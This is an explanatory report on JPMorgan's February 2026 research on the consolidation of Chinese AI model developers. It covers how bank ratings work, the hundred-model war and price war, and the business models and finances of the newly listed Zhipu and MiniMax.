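# JPMorgan's February 2026 call on Chinese AI: consolidation, Zhipu and MiniMax

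## What JPMorgan said in February 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

On 9 February 2026 the American bank JPMorgan sent its clients a research report on China's artificial intelligence industry. Analysts led by Olivia Xu wrote that the number of capable and well-funded model developers in China had fallen from more than 200 to fewer than ten. A model developer is a company that trains its own general-purpose AI models rather than building products on other companies' models. The bank also began covering two newly listed developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, and rated both overweight, the highest of its three ratings.

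Zhipu is a Beijing company that makes the GLM language models. It trades in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology and uses the brand Z.ai abroad. Its shares began trading on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. MiniMax, from Shanghai, listed in the same week. It makes the M-series language models, the video generator Hailuo, and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI companions. Both are independent developers, meaning neither is part of a large internet company.

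JPMorgan presented Zhipu and MiniMax as a way to invest in a global AI market that it expected to reach $1.4 trillion by 2030. Within China, however, it expected the largest AI profits to go to platform companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, which have their own users, payment systems and cloud computing. In November 2026, Zhipu was the bank's first choice among Chinese model developers, according to 智通财经's *小摩：仍看好中国AI模型板块 将智谱(02513)列为板块首选* (2026). By early December, the bank had kept its rating on Zhipu and lowered MiniMax to neutral.

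### How the report's content became known

The February report is not public, so outsiders know it through press accounts. The fullest is *China's AI War* (2026), a long summary by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, with many passages in quotation marks, including the count of developers, "from over 200 to less than 10". Wallstreetcn wrote in Chinese, and the English versions are translations. A second version, Wallstreetcn's *China's AI Battle*, words the same passages differently, so JPMorgan's exact English is uncertain.

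The same goes for the title. The first translation gives it as *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry*, with a subtitle about "Global Layout and Model Innovation Driving a New Generation of Leaders". *AI investing in China* (2026), by the asset manager Janus Henderson, takes a price comparison directly from the report. It cites the report as "China Artificial Intelligence", in the bank's Asia Pacific Equity Research series, dated 9 February, which settles the date and the main title.

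Bloomberg's *Zhipu's 120% surge in HK highlights China's new AI market favorites* (2026) is the best source for JPMorgan's original English wording. It quotes the bank as naming Zhipu and MiniMax its top picks "to capture the next wave of global AI value creation". Most of the bank's other reported statements are paraphrased or translated. The accounts agree on the ratings and the growth rates, but Stock News' *JPMorgan Champions AI Leaders* starts the growth forecasts in 2025, while Wallstreetcn starts them in 2026.

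Some translated accounts name the wrong bank. GMT8 Press, for example, credits the ratings to Morgan Stanley. Chinese financial journalists call JPMorgan "little Mo" (小摩) and Morgan Stanley "big Mo" (大摩), and the nicknames get mixed up in Chinese too. The summary above 卜's Wallstreetcn article on MiniMax's June downgrade, *谁降价谁更弱势！摩根大通：智谱和Minimax做了同样的实验，但结果相反*, uses JPMorgan's full name at the start and "big Mo" at the end.

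The $1.4 trillion is a figure for the global market, even though it comes from a report about China. Deep News' *JPMorgan Initiates MiniMax with Overweight Rating* describes it that way both times it gives the number. The figure therefore doesn't measure what Chinese customers will spend or what Zhipu and MiniMax can expect to earn.

### Ratings, price targets and who pays for them

Each analyst at a bank follows a list of companies. Starting coverage of a company means publishing a first full report on it and then keeping that report up to date. *How to use equity research in your investing*, a guide from JPMorgan's retail bank, Chase, lists the usual contents as the case for the investment, a valuation, the risks and the supporting financial data. The analyst uses the valuation to set a rating and a price target, the share price they expect by a stated date. In February, JPMorgan's targets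 were HK$400 for Zhipu and HK$700 for MiniMax.

An overweight rating from JPMorgan means that its analysts expect a share to do better than a benchmark. Most people take the word to imply a recommendation to buy, and Oninvest's *China's two AI tigers have doubled since their IPOs* explains it that way. The bank prints its definitions at the back of its reports, for example in *Progyny* (2024). In most regions, an overweight share is one that the analysts expect to return more than the average of the shares they cover, over the life of the price target. Neutral means in line with that average, and underweight means below it. For Asia outside Australia and India, however, the bank compares each share with a country's market index. For an overweight rating on Zhipu or MiniMax to be correct, the share therefore had to beat an index. If the index falls by 20% and the share by 10%, the rating is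 correct even though the shareholder has lost money.

J.P. Morgan's coverage of Progyny shows that a stock can be rated overweight even when the price target is below the share price. In September 2024, after the company lost a large client, J.P. Morgan cut its target from $31 to $22. The shares stood at $24.44, so the analysts expected a fall of about 10%. Yet they kept the overweight rating they had given at every update since October 2021, when the shares cost $61.27.

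The most commercially important readers of bank research are fund managers and other investment firms, which pay for it largely through commissions on trades. This is why the analyst ranking in Extel's *A Resilient Year in America Equities Research* weights votes by commission. But a bank may also earn fees from the companies its analysts write about, by arranging their share sales, loans and takeovers. J.P. Morgan warns on the first page of the Progyny report that it does and seeks to do business with companies it covers, and that this may affect its objectivity. Its analysts certify that no part of their pay depends on a specific recommendation, but their pay does depend partly on the whole firm's revenues.

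The banks' own disclosures show how far their ratings lean positive. The newer JPMorgan figures below come from *Growth empowered by high-end MLCC demand* (Mu, 2026), a JPMorgan report on a Chinese maker of ceramic powders. The UBS figures come from UBS's *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*. The "clients" rows give, for each rating, the share of companies that the bank had done investment banking work for in the previous twelve months.

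| | Overweight or buy | Neutral | Underweight or sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, July 2024 | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| – clients | 49% | 46% | 34% |
| JPMorgan, April 2026 | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| – clients | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| UBS, fourth quarter 2025 | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| – clients | 24% | 22% | 25% |

In April 2026 JPMorgan had about four overweight ratings for every underweight one, and UBS had more than seven buys for every sell. These ratios are hard to reconcile with definitions that compare a stock with the average of the stocks the analysts cover. Half of those stocks can beat the average while only an eighth trail it, but only if the few losers do very badly. Comparing stocks with an index avoids this difficulty, since analysts can choose to cover the companies they like.

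It is less clear whether banking fees cause the lean toward overweight ratings. At JPMorgan, companies rated overweight are more often clients than those rated underweight, but at UBS there is almost no difference, and the lean is stronger. The share of companies that are JPMorgan clients also jumped for all three ratings between 2024 and 2026. The bank gives no reason, but a change in counting seems more likely than a rush of new business. Part of the lean probably comes from how analysts choose which companies to cover, because they have little reason to take on a small new company only to advise against it. Because overweight is JPMorgan's most common rating, two overweight ratings are not very informative on their own, and the forecasts and reasoning behind them deserve more attention.

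### How a model developer earns and spends

The most direct way for a developer to sell a model is through an API, which gives a customer's own software access to the model over the internet. Customers usually pay by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes. Osawa reported for The Information that in late 2025 MiniMax charged $1.20 per million output tokens for its M2 model, while the American developer Anthropic charged $15 for Claude Sonnet. At those prices, a coding job that produces five million tokens would cost $6 with M2 and $75 with Claude Sonnet.

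Developers charge different rates for new input, cached (already stored) input and output, so analysts compare them using a blended token price, an average that depends on the assumed mix of the three. JPMorgan's June 2026 comparison, as 卜 describes it, assumed ten input tokens for each output token, with 80% of the input cached. If a model costs 5 yuan per million tokens for new input, 1 yuan for cached input and 20 yuan for output, its input averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 yuan per million tokens, and its blended price is (10 × 1.8 + 20) ÷ 11, or about 3.45 yuan.

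Subscribers pay a fixed fee per month or year. Zhipu sells programmers a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan, and raised its price by 30% in February 2026, according to Bloomberg. If customers stay after such an increase, the company has pricing power, meaning it can raise or hold prices without losing them. Consumer apps earn a small amount from each of many users. Companion apps such as Talkie brought in 35% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Wallstreetcn.

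On-premise deployment, which means installing the model on the customer's own computers, supplied 85% of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, JPMorgan's explanation is that regulated customers such as government bodies, banks and state-owned companies typically require it. That may be only part of the reason, because the broker GF Securities (广发证券) found in *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026) that internet and technology companies made up more than half of Zhipu's on-premise business from 2022 to 2024.

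Many Chinese developers also publish the trained parameters of their models, known as open weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the models without buying access. This helps the models spread quickly, but makes it harder to charge a high price for them.

Computing is the largest expense. Training is the computing that produces a model, and inference is the computing that runs it for users. Companies pay for training before a model's first sale, while inference costs grow with every request. According to 广发证券, Zhipu had revenue of RMB 190 million in the first half of 2025 and spent RMB 1.6 billion on research and development. Of that spending, RMB 1.15 billion went to computing services, about six times revenue.

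JPMorgan expected computing costs to shift from training to inference, with training falling from 93% of Zhipu's computing costs in 2025 to 32% in 2030, and from 80% to 28% at MiniMax. The companies record training as research and development, but inference for paying customers as a direct cost of sales. As usage grows, whether each sale makes money therefore depends increasingly on the cost of inference.

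### The financial measures

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. Zhipu's on-premise business had a gross margin of 59.1% in the first half of 2025. Its cloud business, which includes the API, had a margin of −0.4%, meaning its direct costs slightly exceeded its revenue. Gross margin excludes training costs, so a developer can report a healthy gross margin and a very large loss in the same year. An industry's profit pool is all the profit made in it, broken down by type of company.

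Annualized recurring revenue (ARR) is the current month's subscription and usage revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that bills $10 million in June has an ARR of $120 million, even if it billed half as much in January. ARR can overstate the next year's revenue if customers leave.

The compound annual growth rate (CAGR) is the constant yearly rate that would turn the first figure into the last. It equals the last figure divided by the first, raised to the power of one over the number of years between them, minus one. Zhipu's revenue rose roughly fivefold in two years, from about RMB 60 million in 2022 to RMB 310 million in 2024, and 广发证券 puts the CAGR at over 130%. A rate this high depends heavily on the number of years counted and on the small starting figure.

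To judge whether a share is expensive, analysts compare its price with what the company earns. The price-to-earnings multiple is the share price divided by the yearly profit per share, so a share that costs HK$100 and earns HK$5 trades at 20 times earnings. Zhipu and MiniMax make losses, so they have no meaningful multiple of current earnings. Analysts can instead use the price-to-sales multiple, which is the company's market value divided by its yearly revenue. In June 2026 JPMorgan valued Zhipu at 57 times the sales it expected for 2027, and MiniMax at 29 times. Such multiples make sense only if much of that revenue eventually becomes profit.

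The other way around the problem is to forecast profit for a distant year and discount it to the present. Discounting reduces a future sum because investors have to wait for it and may never receive it. Analysts divide the sum by (1 + r)ⁿ, where r is the yearly discount rate and n is the number of years. At a rate of 15%, HK$100 due in four years is worth about HK$57 today. If it is due in five years, it is worth about HK$50. At a rate of 10%, HK$100 due in four years is worth about HK$68. A price target calculated this way can therefore change substantially without any change in the company's current business.

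## How China went from more than 200 model developers to fewer than ten

### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and over the following year companies, universities and research institutes across China built language models. The Chinese press called this the "hundred-model war" (百模大战). Colville's *Hundred Model War* traces the phrase to AI entrepreneurs in early 2023. As early as that March, one of them predicted on a podcast that competition would leave only a few strong models. State media later took up the phrase as a sign of national strength.

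Entering the market was easy because the government regulated AI companies loosely and developers did not have to start from nothing. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese labs first built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Colville adds that some companies launched a model mainly to look as if they were keeping up with political demands, and that many of the resulting models closely resembled ChatGPT.

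By the end of May 2023 China had at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters each, according to a research institute's count cited in Asia News Network's *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (2023). By October there were 238. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, gave that number at a forum in Shenzhen and called the repeated launches "a huge waste of resources", as Deng reported. Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources* (2023) says that Li took the number from a third-party report and that developers had yet to find viable business models.

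### The price war of 2024

With so many similar models available, developers competed on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, priced its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, undercut it slightly within days. Alibaba then cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. A developer charging 0.5 yuan instead of 20 would have to process 40 times as many input tokens to earn the same revenue.

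By July, according to Colville, the *People's Daily* website was reporting on a "Hundred Model Price War". The platform companies could fund low prices with income from advertising, shopping or games, while start-ups had to use their investors' money. Low pricing continued after 2024. *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, by the brokerage analysts Zhang and Chen (2026), still described Chinese developers as willing to sell at close to cost to gain market share.

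### DeepSeek's R1 and the start-ups that stopped

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Its capability and efficiency surprised investors so much that the American chip designer Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US history. DeepSeek also published the model's weights, which mattered more to weaker Chinese developers because they could now download a better model than the ones they were spending money to train.

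Six start-ups were known as China's AI "tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Two of them, 01.AI and Baichuan, stopped competing to build the largest general-purpose models. Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI's founder, said in January 2025 that the company would concentrate on smaller models and business applications instead. Baichuan narrowed its work to medicine and built the medical model it released in August 2025 on top of Alibaba's Qwen. Neither company closed, and Meinhardt and colleagues still listed both in December 2025 among the Chinese start-ups pursuing open models, so a list of names can overstate how many companies train frontier models from scratch.

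The stronger developers released models faster and more openly. In July 2025 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, published a large model that was good at coding. Alibaba improved Qwen within about a week, according to Advisor Perspectives' *China’s AI Strategy Relies on Frenzy and Frenemies* (2025), which credits open publication for letting companies learn so quickly from rivals. MiniMax and the Shanghai start-up StepFun released new models the same month, Shenzhen Government Online reported. Even Baidu, which had long defended closed models, had published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June.

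### The causes JPMorgan gave

According to Wallstreetcn, JPMorgan attributed the consolidation to rising training costs, growing barriers to obtaining computing power and the difficulty of earning revenue. These problems make each other worse. A new model stays competitive only briefly, and JPMorgan put the industry's average interval between new models at three to four months, so developers have to keep paying for training. If price competition keeps revenue low, they need investors to fund the next round. JPMorgan expected even the two companies it recommended to need outside money, estimating that Zhipu would need RMB 5 billion in each of 2026 and 2027, and MiniMax $700 million.

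The South China Morning Post reported that Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, had predicted at a conference that smaller companies would drop out because of the cost. Big models required thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for AI, Su said.

American export controls made those chips harder to get. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, engineers described Huawei's AI chips, the main Chinese alternative, as roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers still trained frontier models largely on recent Nvidia-class hardware, which they accessed through partners outside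 China. Adapting a model to Chinese chips also takes up engineers' time. A large company can handle these difficulties more easily than a start-up with a few hundred employees.

But the controls cannot explain the timing of the shakeout, because they were already in force when the rush began, and the number of models still tripled between May and October 2023. Shen and Ao report in *China's tech giants set to lead AI growth in 2026* that JPMorgan's own analysts, in their outlook for 2026, thought chip shortages were unlikely to be a significant obstacle in the short term. That outlook was mostly about large companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, so it is compatible with the February report if scarce chips mainly hurt smaller developers.

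The controls also encouraged the surviving developers to use computing power more efficiently. Many adopted a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Graylin told DW that the restrictions had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient".

There is better evidence that revenue was a problem. JPMorgan acknowledged in the same outlook that there was no "clear evidence" yet of AI earning money. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin and colleagues found that chatbots and other text services still earned little in China, though customers did pay for video generation. Developers increasingly depended on customers abroad. According to 智通财经, JPMorgan wrote in November 2026 that demand for uses other than coding was arriving later than it had expected.

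Open weights probably account for many of the exits, though Wallstreetcn's summary does not list them among JPMorgan's causes. A hospital software company that wanted its own model in 2023 had a reason to train one. By 2025 it could adapt Qwen or DeepSeek for much less. JPMorgan made a related argument about sales in July 2026. According to Xu's *摩根大通：开源潮下中国AI进入“赢家多吃”时代，上调智谱目标价至2000港元*, the bank said that open publication helps developers with strong models and exposes weak ones to faster price comparison. Open weights can reduce the number of small developers but also add large ones, because a rich newcomer can catch up more easily when its engineers can study the best models and the methods behind them.

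### What "more than 200" counts

Wallstreetcn gives no source or starting date for JPMorgan's "over 200". The figure most likely dates from autumn 2023, when two counts came out just above 200. One of them, the 238 that Li quoted, counts models, so a company that released three models would be counted three times.

The other count is closer to JPMorgan's wording. A white paper from Beijing's science and technology commission found 122 teams developing large models in the city, about half the national total, according to Finet (2023). That implies roughly 240 teams in China. But a team can be a university group or a company department, and the white paper counted teams regardless of their funding or the quality of their models.

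Stricter counts were much lower. Colville wrote in mid-2024 that China had over 300 large language models, but that government statisticians considered only about 100 of them substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* put the number of companies developing models at about 50.

China's official registry of generative AI services was still growing in February 2026, when JPMorgan described a shrinking field. Companies must file any generative AI service they offer to the Chinese public with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had accepted 748 services by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital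 Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), bringing the total to about 796.

The registry is consistent with JPMorgan's account because its total is cumulative, so a company that stops training models stays in it. One company can also register several services. Services that only call a registered model through an API go on a separate local list, but a registered service can still run on an adapted open model. Beijing alone had more than 200 registered models by January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

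Frost & Sullivan, a market research firm, did count companies, and found over 200 that sold AI applications to Chinese businesses. But most of what these companies sold in 2024 was older AI for tasks such as classification and prediction, and they are not necessarily model developers.

JPMorgan's comparison therefore probably uses a loose standard for the starting number and a strict one for the final number. China never had 200 capable and well-funded model developers. If the 50 companies of 2024 are a fairer starting point, the fall to fewer than ten is about 80% rather than 95%.

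### Which companies could meet the description

Wallstreetcn's account does not name the companies in JPMorgan's count of fewer than ten. The table below shows the evidence for the most likely candidates as of February 2026. Much of the evidence on models comes from Meinhardt and colleagues' list of the 25 open models that users rated highest in December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Developers can tune models to do well on such rankings, so small differences mean little. Not all the large internet companies publish their best models, so the evidence for these companies includes Fortune's (2026) descriptions of their products. Evidence for some of the start-ups comes from a Standard & Poor's research note by Johnston and Incera (2026) and from a CNN analysis published by Egypt Independent.

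| Developer | Evidence of capable models | Evidence of money |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao, China's most-used AI app, with 100 million daily users over the February 2026 holiday (Fortune) | Advertising on Douyin and TikTok |
| Alibaba | Nine of the 25 open models | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Tencent | Its own models, though a step behind its rivals (Fortune) | Games, advertising and payments |
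| Baidu | Tied for first place with the best American models on Chatbot Arena | Search advertising |
| DeepSeek | Seven of the 25 | Its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Moonshot | Three of the 25 | Alibaba's backing; $500 million raised in December 2025 |
| Zhipu | Three of the 25 | $560 million from its listing (Egypt Independent) |
| MiniMax | None of the 25, but a February 2026 model close to Western rivals in specialised tests (Johnston and Incera) | $620 million from its listing (Egypt Independent) |
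| StepFun | A new model in July 2025 (Shenzhen Government Online) | More than RMB 5 billion raised in January 2026 |
| Meituan | One of the 25 | A large food-delivery business |
| Xiaomi | Its own language models | Phones, appliances and cars |

The first nine companies fit "fewer than ten", but adding Meituan and Xiaomi makes eleven. Meituan is hard to exclude because its LongCat model was level with DeepSeek's on Chatbot Arena when MiniMax had no model among the 25. Meinhardt and colleagues, counting only open developers, found "more than a dozen" Chinese organisations still releasing powerful models, including Huawei and the non-profit Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

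A stricter reader could also drop StepFun, which had achieved less than the other start-ups, and Tencent, whose models trailed those of its main rivals. That would leave seven of the first nine. JPMorgan's number is reasonable as a count of companies that could pay for several more generations of frontier models, but it depends on a judgement about each borderline company.

### Fewer developers do not make a concentrated market

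A market is concentrated when a few companies have most of the sales or usage. It can become less concentrated even as the number of developers falls. Suppose that the five largest of 200 developers have 18% of the market each. If 190 of the small ones leave and the other five small ones grow until all ten companies are the same size, the combined share of the original top five falls from 90% to 50%.

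| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 200 | 10 |
| Share of the largest | 18% | 10% |
| Combined share of the top five | 90% | 50% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index | about 1,620 | 1,000 |

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Before the exits, the five large companies contribute 5 × 18² = 1,620 and the 195 small ones together add less than 1. Afterwards the total is 10 × 10² = 1,000. The market has become less concentrated even though the number of developers has fallen by 95%.

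The available market shares for China suggest that usage was concentrated well before February 2026. In the first half of 2025, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, led the market for selling access to models, ahead of Alibaba and Baidu. Caixin Global (2025) puts its share at 37.5%, which alone would add about 1,400 to the concentration index. If a hundred developers with almost no customers had left the market, the index would hardly have changed.

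Later figures also point to ByteDance, although they do not show its market share. ByteDance's Doubao had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026 and processed over 180 trillion tokens a day, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). In March, the National Data Administration put the national total at 140 trillion a day, Fortune reported. Doubao's figure is higher than that total, so either usage grew very quickly in between or the two bodies counted tokens differently.

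The market for AI applications is far more dispersed. The five largest sellers in Frost & Sullivan's study earned a little over 30% of revenue in 2024.

Consolidation had not ended the price war facing Zhipu and MiniMax by June 2026, although investors often expect a shakeout to do so. The companies that left were mostly too small to set prices, and those that remain include platform companies that can afford to sell models cheaply for years. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were still competing aggressively on price that month, with Zhipu and DeepSeek building models of a trillion parameters. JPMorgan also argued in June that DeepSeek's newest models had lowered the price of "good enough" AI, as 卜 reported.

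### From February to December 2026

In June, Alex Yao, JPMorgan's head of China equity research, restated the February argument. Yao told the *South China Morning Post* that the market was moving from the hundred-model war towards a small group of globally competitive companies, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site, whose account gives no new count of developers. Yao put less weight on which companies could afford to train models and more on which could offer customers "measurable business value". On this view, Chinese models could trail the best American ones without losing much business, because American models are hard to get in China and a model as capable as a competent master's graduate is good enough for real work.

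Yao also thought people exaggerate Chinese consumers' reluctance to pay for software. ByteDance had begun to test this in early May with Doubao subscriptions at 68 to 500 yuan a month, while Alibaba and Tencent had not yet introduced any. JPMorgan saw more money in selling to businesses, a market it estimated to be about four times as large as the consumer market worldwide.

The Shanghai conference a month later offered some evidence of a shakeout. More than 100 models had been on show there in 2025, and Graylin and colleagues found that the number had since "fallen dramatically", although regional champions remained. Attendance is only a rough guide to how many developers are left, since a company can keep training models without exhibiting.

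Meanwhile, companies from other industries were entering the market. In *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa compares this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all training language models from scratch. The Chinese counterparts are evidently the game maker miHoYo, Xiaomi and Meituan. They do not need to earn money from models soon, so the pressures that drove out start-ups affect them much less.

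DeepSeek is an even clearer exception to the idea that developers must earn revenue to survive. By July 2026 it was partly state-owned and had no conventional business model, according to Graylin and colleagues, who attribute its valuation to its status as a national champion and to expected state support. Zhipu, by contrast, raised about HK$31.4 billion that month by selling new shares, roughly seven times the proceeds of its listing, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Moonshot was also still developing new models in September, when investors were waiting for the next versions of its Kimi models and of DeepSeek's, MiniMax's and Zhipu's, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

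The year's best-known takeover fight was over Manus, which makes AI agents that run on other companies' models. Tencent was reportedly buying it for more than Meta had offered, but a sale would not change the number of model developers.

The broader industry kept growing. The regulator accepted 449 more services between March and October, slightly more than in all of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245. Founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of the year, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. Most presumably build on existing models, which are now cheap or free.

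By JPMorgan's standard, the number of developers probably rose slightly after February. At least four of the five independent start-ups in the table were still developing flagship models in the autumn, ByteDance and Alibaba remained strong, and the newcomers had money from other businesses. A count of ten to twelve fits this evidence better than one below ten.

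## Zhipu and MiniMax when they listed in January 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish audited accounts before they could sell shares to the public in Hong Kong. Both companies trained their own models and were losing money, but they had little else in common. Zhipu mostly installed models for Chinese organisations, while MiniMax mostly sold apps to people outside China.

### The share sales

Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax listed a day later. Zhipu offered 37,419,500 shares at HK$116.20 each, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm that advised on the sale. That comes to HK$4.35 billion, the amount most often reported, but Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* puts the gross proceeds at HK$5.0 billion. The difference matches the 15% over-allotment option described in uSMART's *AI Large-Model Developer Knowledge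 Atlas Launches Hong Kong Listing*. The banks evidently used all of this option, which lets them sell extra shares when demand is strong.

The offer price valued Zhipu at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That was about 65 times its 2025 revenue. MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165 and raised about $620 million. It listed under Chapter 18C, the exchange's rules for technology companies that cannot yet pass its usual financial tests.

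Cornerstone investors, who commit to a fixed purchase before the sale and usually have to hold the shares for six months, bought a large part of both offerings. Zhipu's 11 cornerstone investors put in over HK$2.98 billion, according to Conventus Law. MiniMax's 14, including Alibaba, put in about HK$2.7 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. This left relatively few shares for other investors to trade in the first months.

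### Zhipu's origins and products

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, as its legal adviser Linklaters (2026) notes. Its founders, including computer science professor Tang Jie and chief executive Zhang Peng, set up the company in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Its investors before the listing included its rivals Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, and investment funds owned by local governments.

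In 2024 Zhipu was China's second-largest developer of general-purpose models by revenue and the largest independent one. But the market was fragmented, and uSMART puts Zhipu's share at 6.6%.

Half of Zhipu's 2025 revenue, RMB 366 million, came from installing GLM models for businesses and public bodies. Another RMB 166 million came from "enterprise-level agents", which combine a model with a customer's documents and software to carry out whole tasks. The API and other cloud services brought in RMB 190 million, almost four times as much as in 2024.

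The GLM Coding Plan had attracted more than 242,000 paying developers by the time Zhipu published its annual results, but it probably contributed little to 2025 revenue. Companies normally record subscription income over the period the customer has paid for. Zhipu recorded only RMB 56 million, or 8% of its revenue, that way. It recorded the income from each of its other sales all at once, for example when a customer accepted a finished installation.

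Zhipu became less dependent on individual customers. Its largest customer supplied 19% of revenue in 2024, and no customer supplied more than 10% in 2025.

### Why banks and state bodies want their own copy

A bank that uses an API to summarise loan applications sends each applicant's income and debts to another company's computers. If the bank runs the model on its own servers, the data stays inside the bank, which can show its regulator who had access. Government offices often keep sensitive documents on networks with no internet connection, where an API would not work. An installed model also stays the same until the customer updates it, which is useful to an organisation that has spent months testing it.

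Since Zhipu publishes the weights of many GLM models, a bank with good engineers could install one without Zhipu's help. Customers are therefore paying largely for services such as connecting the model to their databases, adapting it to their documents and fixing it when it fails.

Zhipu's main expense in an on-premise sale is its engineers' time for this work, and each new customer needs more of it. The customer provides the computers, so Zhipu pays nothing extra when the bank's staff use the model more. Zhipu's gross margin fell from 66.0% in 2024 to 59.1% in the first half of 2025 and 48.8% for the whole year, because it put more staff and other resources into meeting customers' requests.

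A cloud sale needs hardly any engineering time per customer, but Zhipu has to pay for the computing behind every answer, so its profit depends on how fully it uses the servers it rents. Suppose a server costs RMB 100 an hour to rent and brings in RMB 200 an hour when fully used. The gross margin is 50% at full use and zero at half use, when revenue only covers the rent.

Zhipu's cloud margin was slightly negative in the first half of 2025 but 18.9% for the full year. The company attributes the improvement over 2024 to more efficient inference, larger scale and higher prices. Subtracting the first half from the full year gives a cloud margin of about 22% in the second half, against about 44% for on-premise work. The gap between the two margins shrank from about 60 percentage points in the first half to about 22 in the second. The prospectus figures, which end in June, therefore make Zhipu's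 cloud business look weaker than it was when the shares began trading.

### MiniMax's origins and products

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in Shanghai in 2022 and runs it as chairman and chief executive. Yan had worked on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, before turning to language. miHoYo, the studio behind the video game *Genshin Impact*, was one of MiniMax's first investors, and The Edge Singapore describes it as still a key client.

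Alibaba owned 13.7% of MiniMax before the listing, miHoYo 6.4% and Tencent 2.6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*. Yan controls MiniMax through a class of shares with ten votes each, although the article calls the three companies controlling shareholders.

MiniMax worked on text, sound and video from early on. It launched its first text model in April 2022, Talkie in June 2023 and Xingye, Talkie's Chinese counterpart, that September, according to its list of milestones for investors. Hailuo followed in August 2024. The table below covers the first nine months of 2025 and comes from the listing document MiniMax published in December. The average spending figures exclude advertising income.

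| Product | Revenue | Share | Monthly users | Paying users | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | $18.8 million | 35% | 20.1 million | 1.39 million | $5 |
| Hailuo | $17.5 million | 33% | 5.6 million | 311,000 | $56 |
| API and other business services | $15.4 million | 29% | 16,000 | 2,500 | $6,167 |
| Audio and agent apps | $1.8 million | 3% | 1.9 million | 70,000 | $26 |

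Talkie and Xingye had by far the most users but earned little per user. About 60% of their revenue came from advertising. In 2024 MiniMax's largest customer paid it $9.4 million, more than all its API and business customers combined, so that customer was almost certainly an intermediary that places advertisements in the apps.

Hailuo accounted for about half of MiniMax's growth in the first nine months of 2025. It had earned nothing in the same period of 2024 because it had only just launched. People who make videos for work or as a serious hobby seem willing to pay much more than people who chat with an AI companion.

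MiniMax's revenue mix was changing again by the end of the year. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives full-year revenue of $79.0 million, of which $26.0 million came from the API and other business services. Those services therefore earned about $10.5 million in the fourth quarter, or 41% of that quarter's revenue, roughly double their quarterly average over the first three quarters. The increase followed the release of M2, a model designed for coding and agents.

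Customers outside mainland China supplied 73% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. This reduced its exposure to the price war at home and to Chinese consumers' reluctance to pay for software, but made it more dependent on foreign courts and regulators.

### How the apps help to build the models

MiniMax told investors that feedback from its growing user base helps it improve its products quickly. Companion apps produce a lot of this feedback. A user who dislikes a reply can ask for another, rewrite the question or close the app. A developer can turn these reactions into pairs of better and worse answers and train a model to prefer the better ones. Video users give similar signals when they keep some clips and discard others. By the end of 2025, they had made more than 600 million videos with MiniMax's models.

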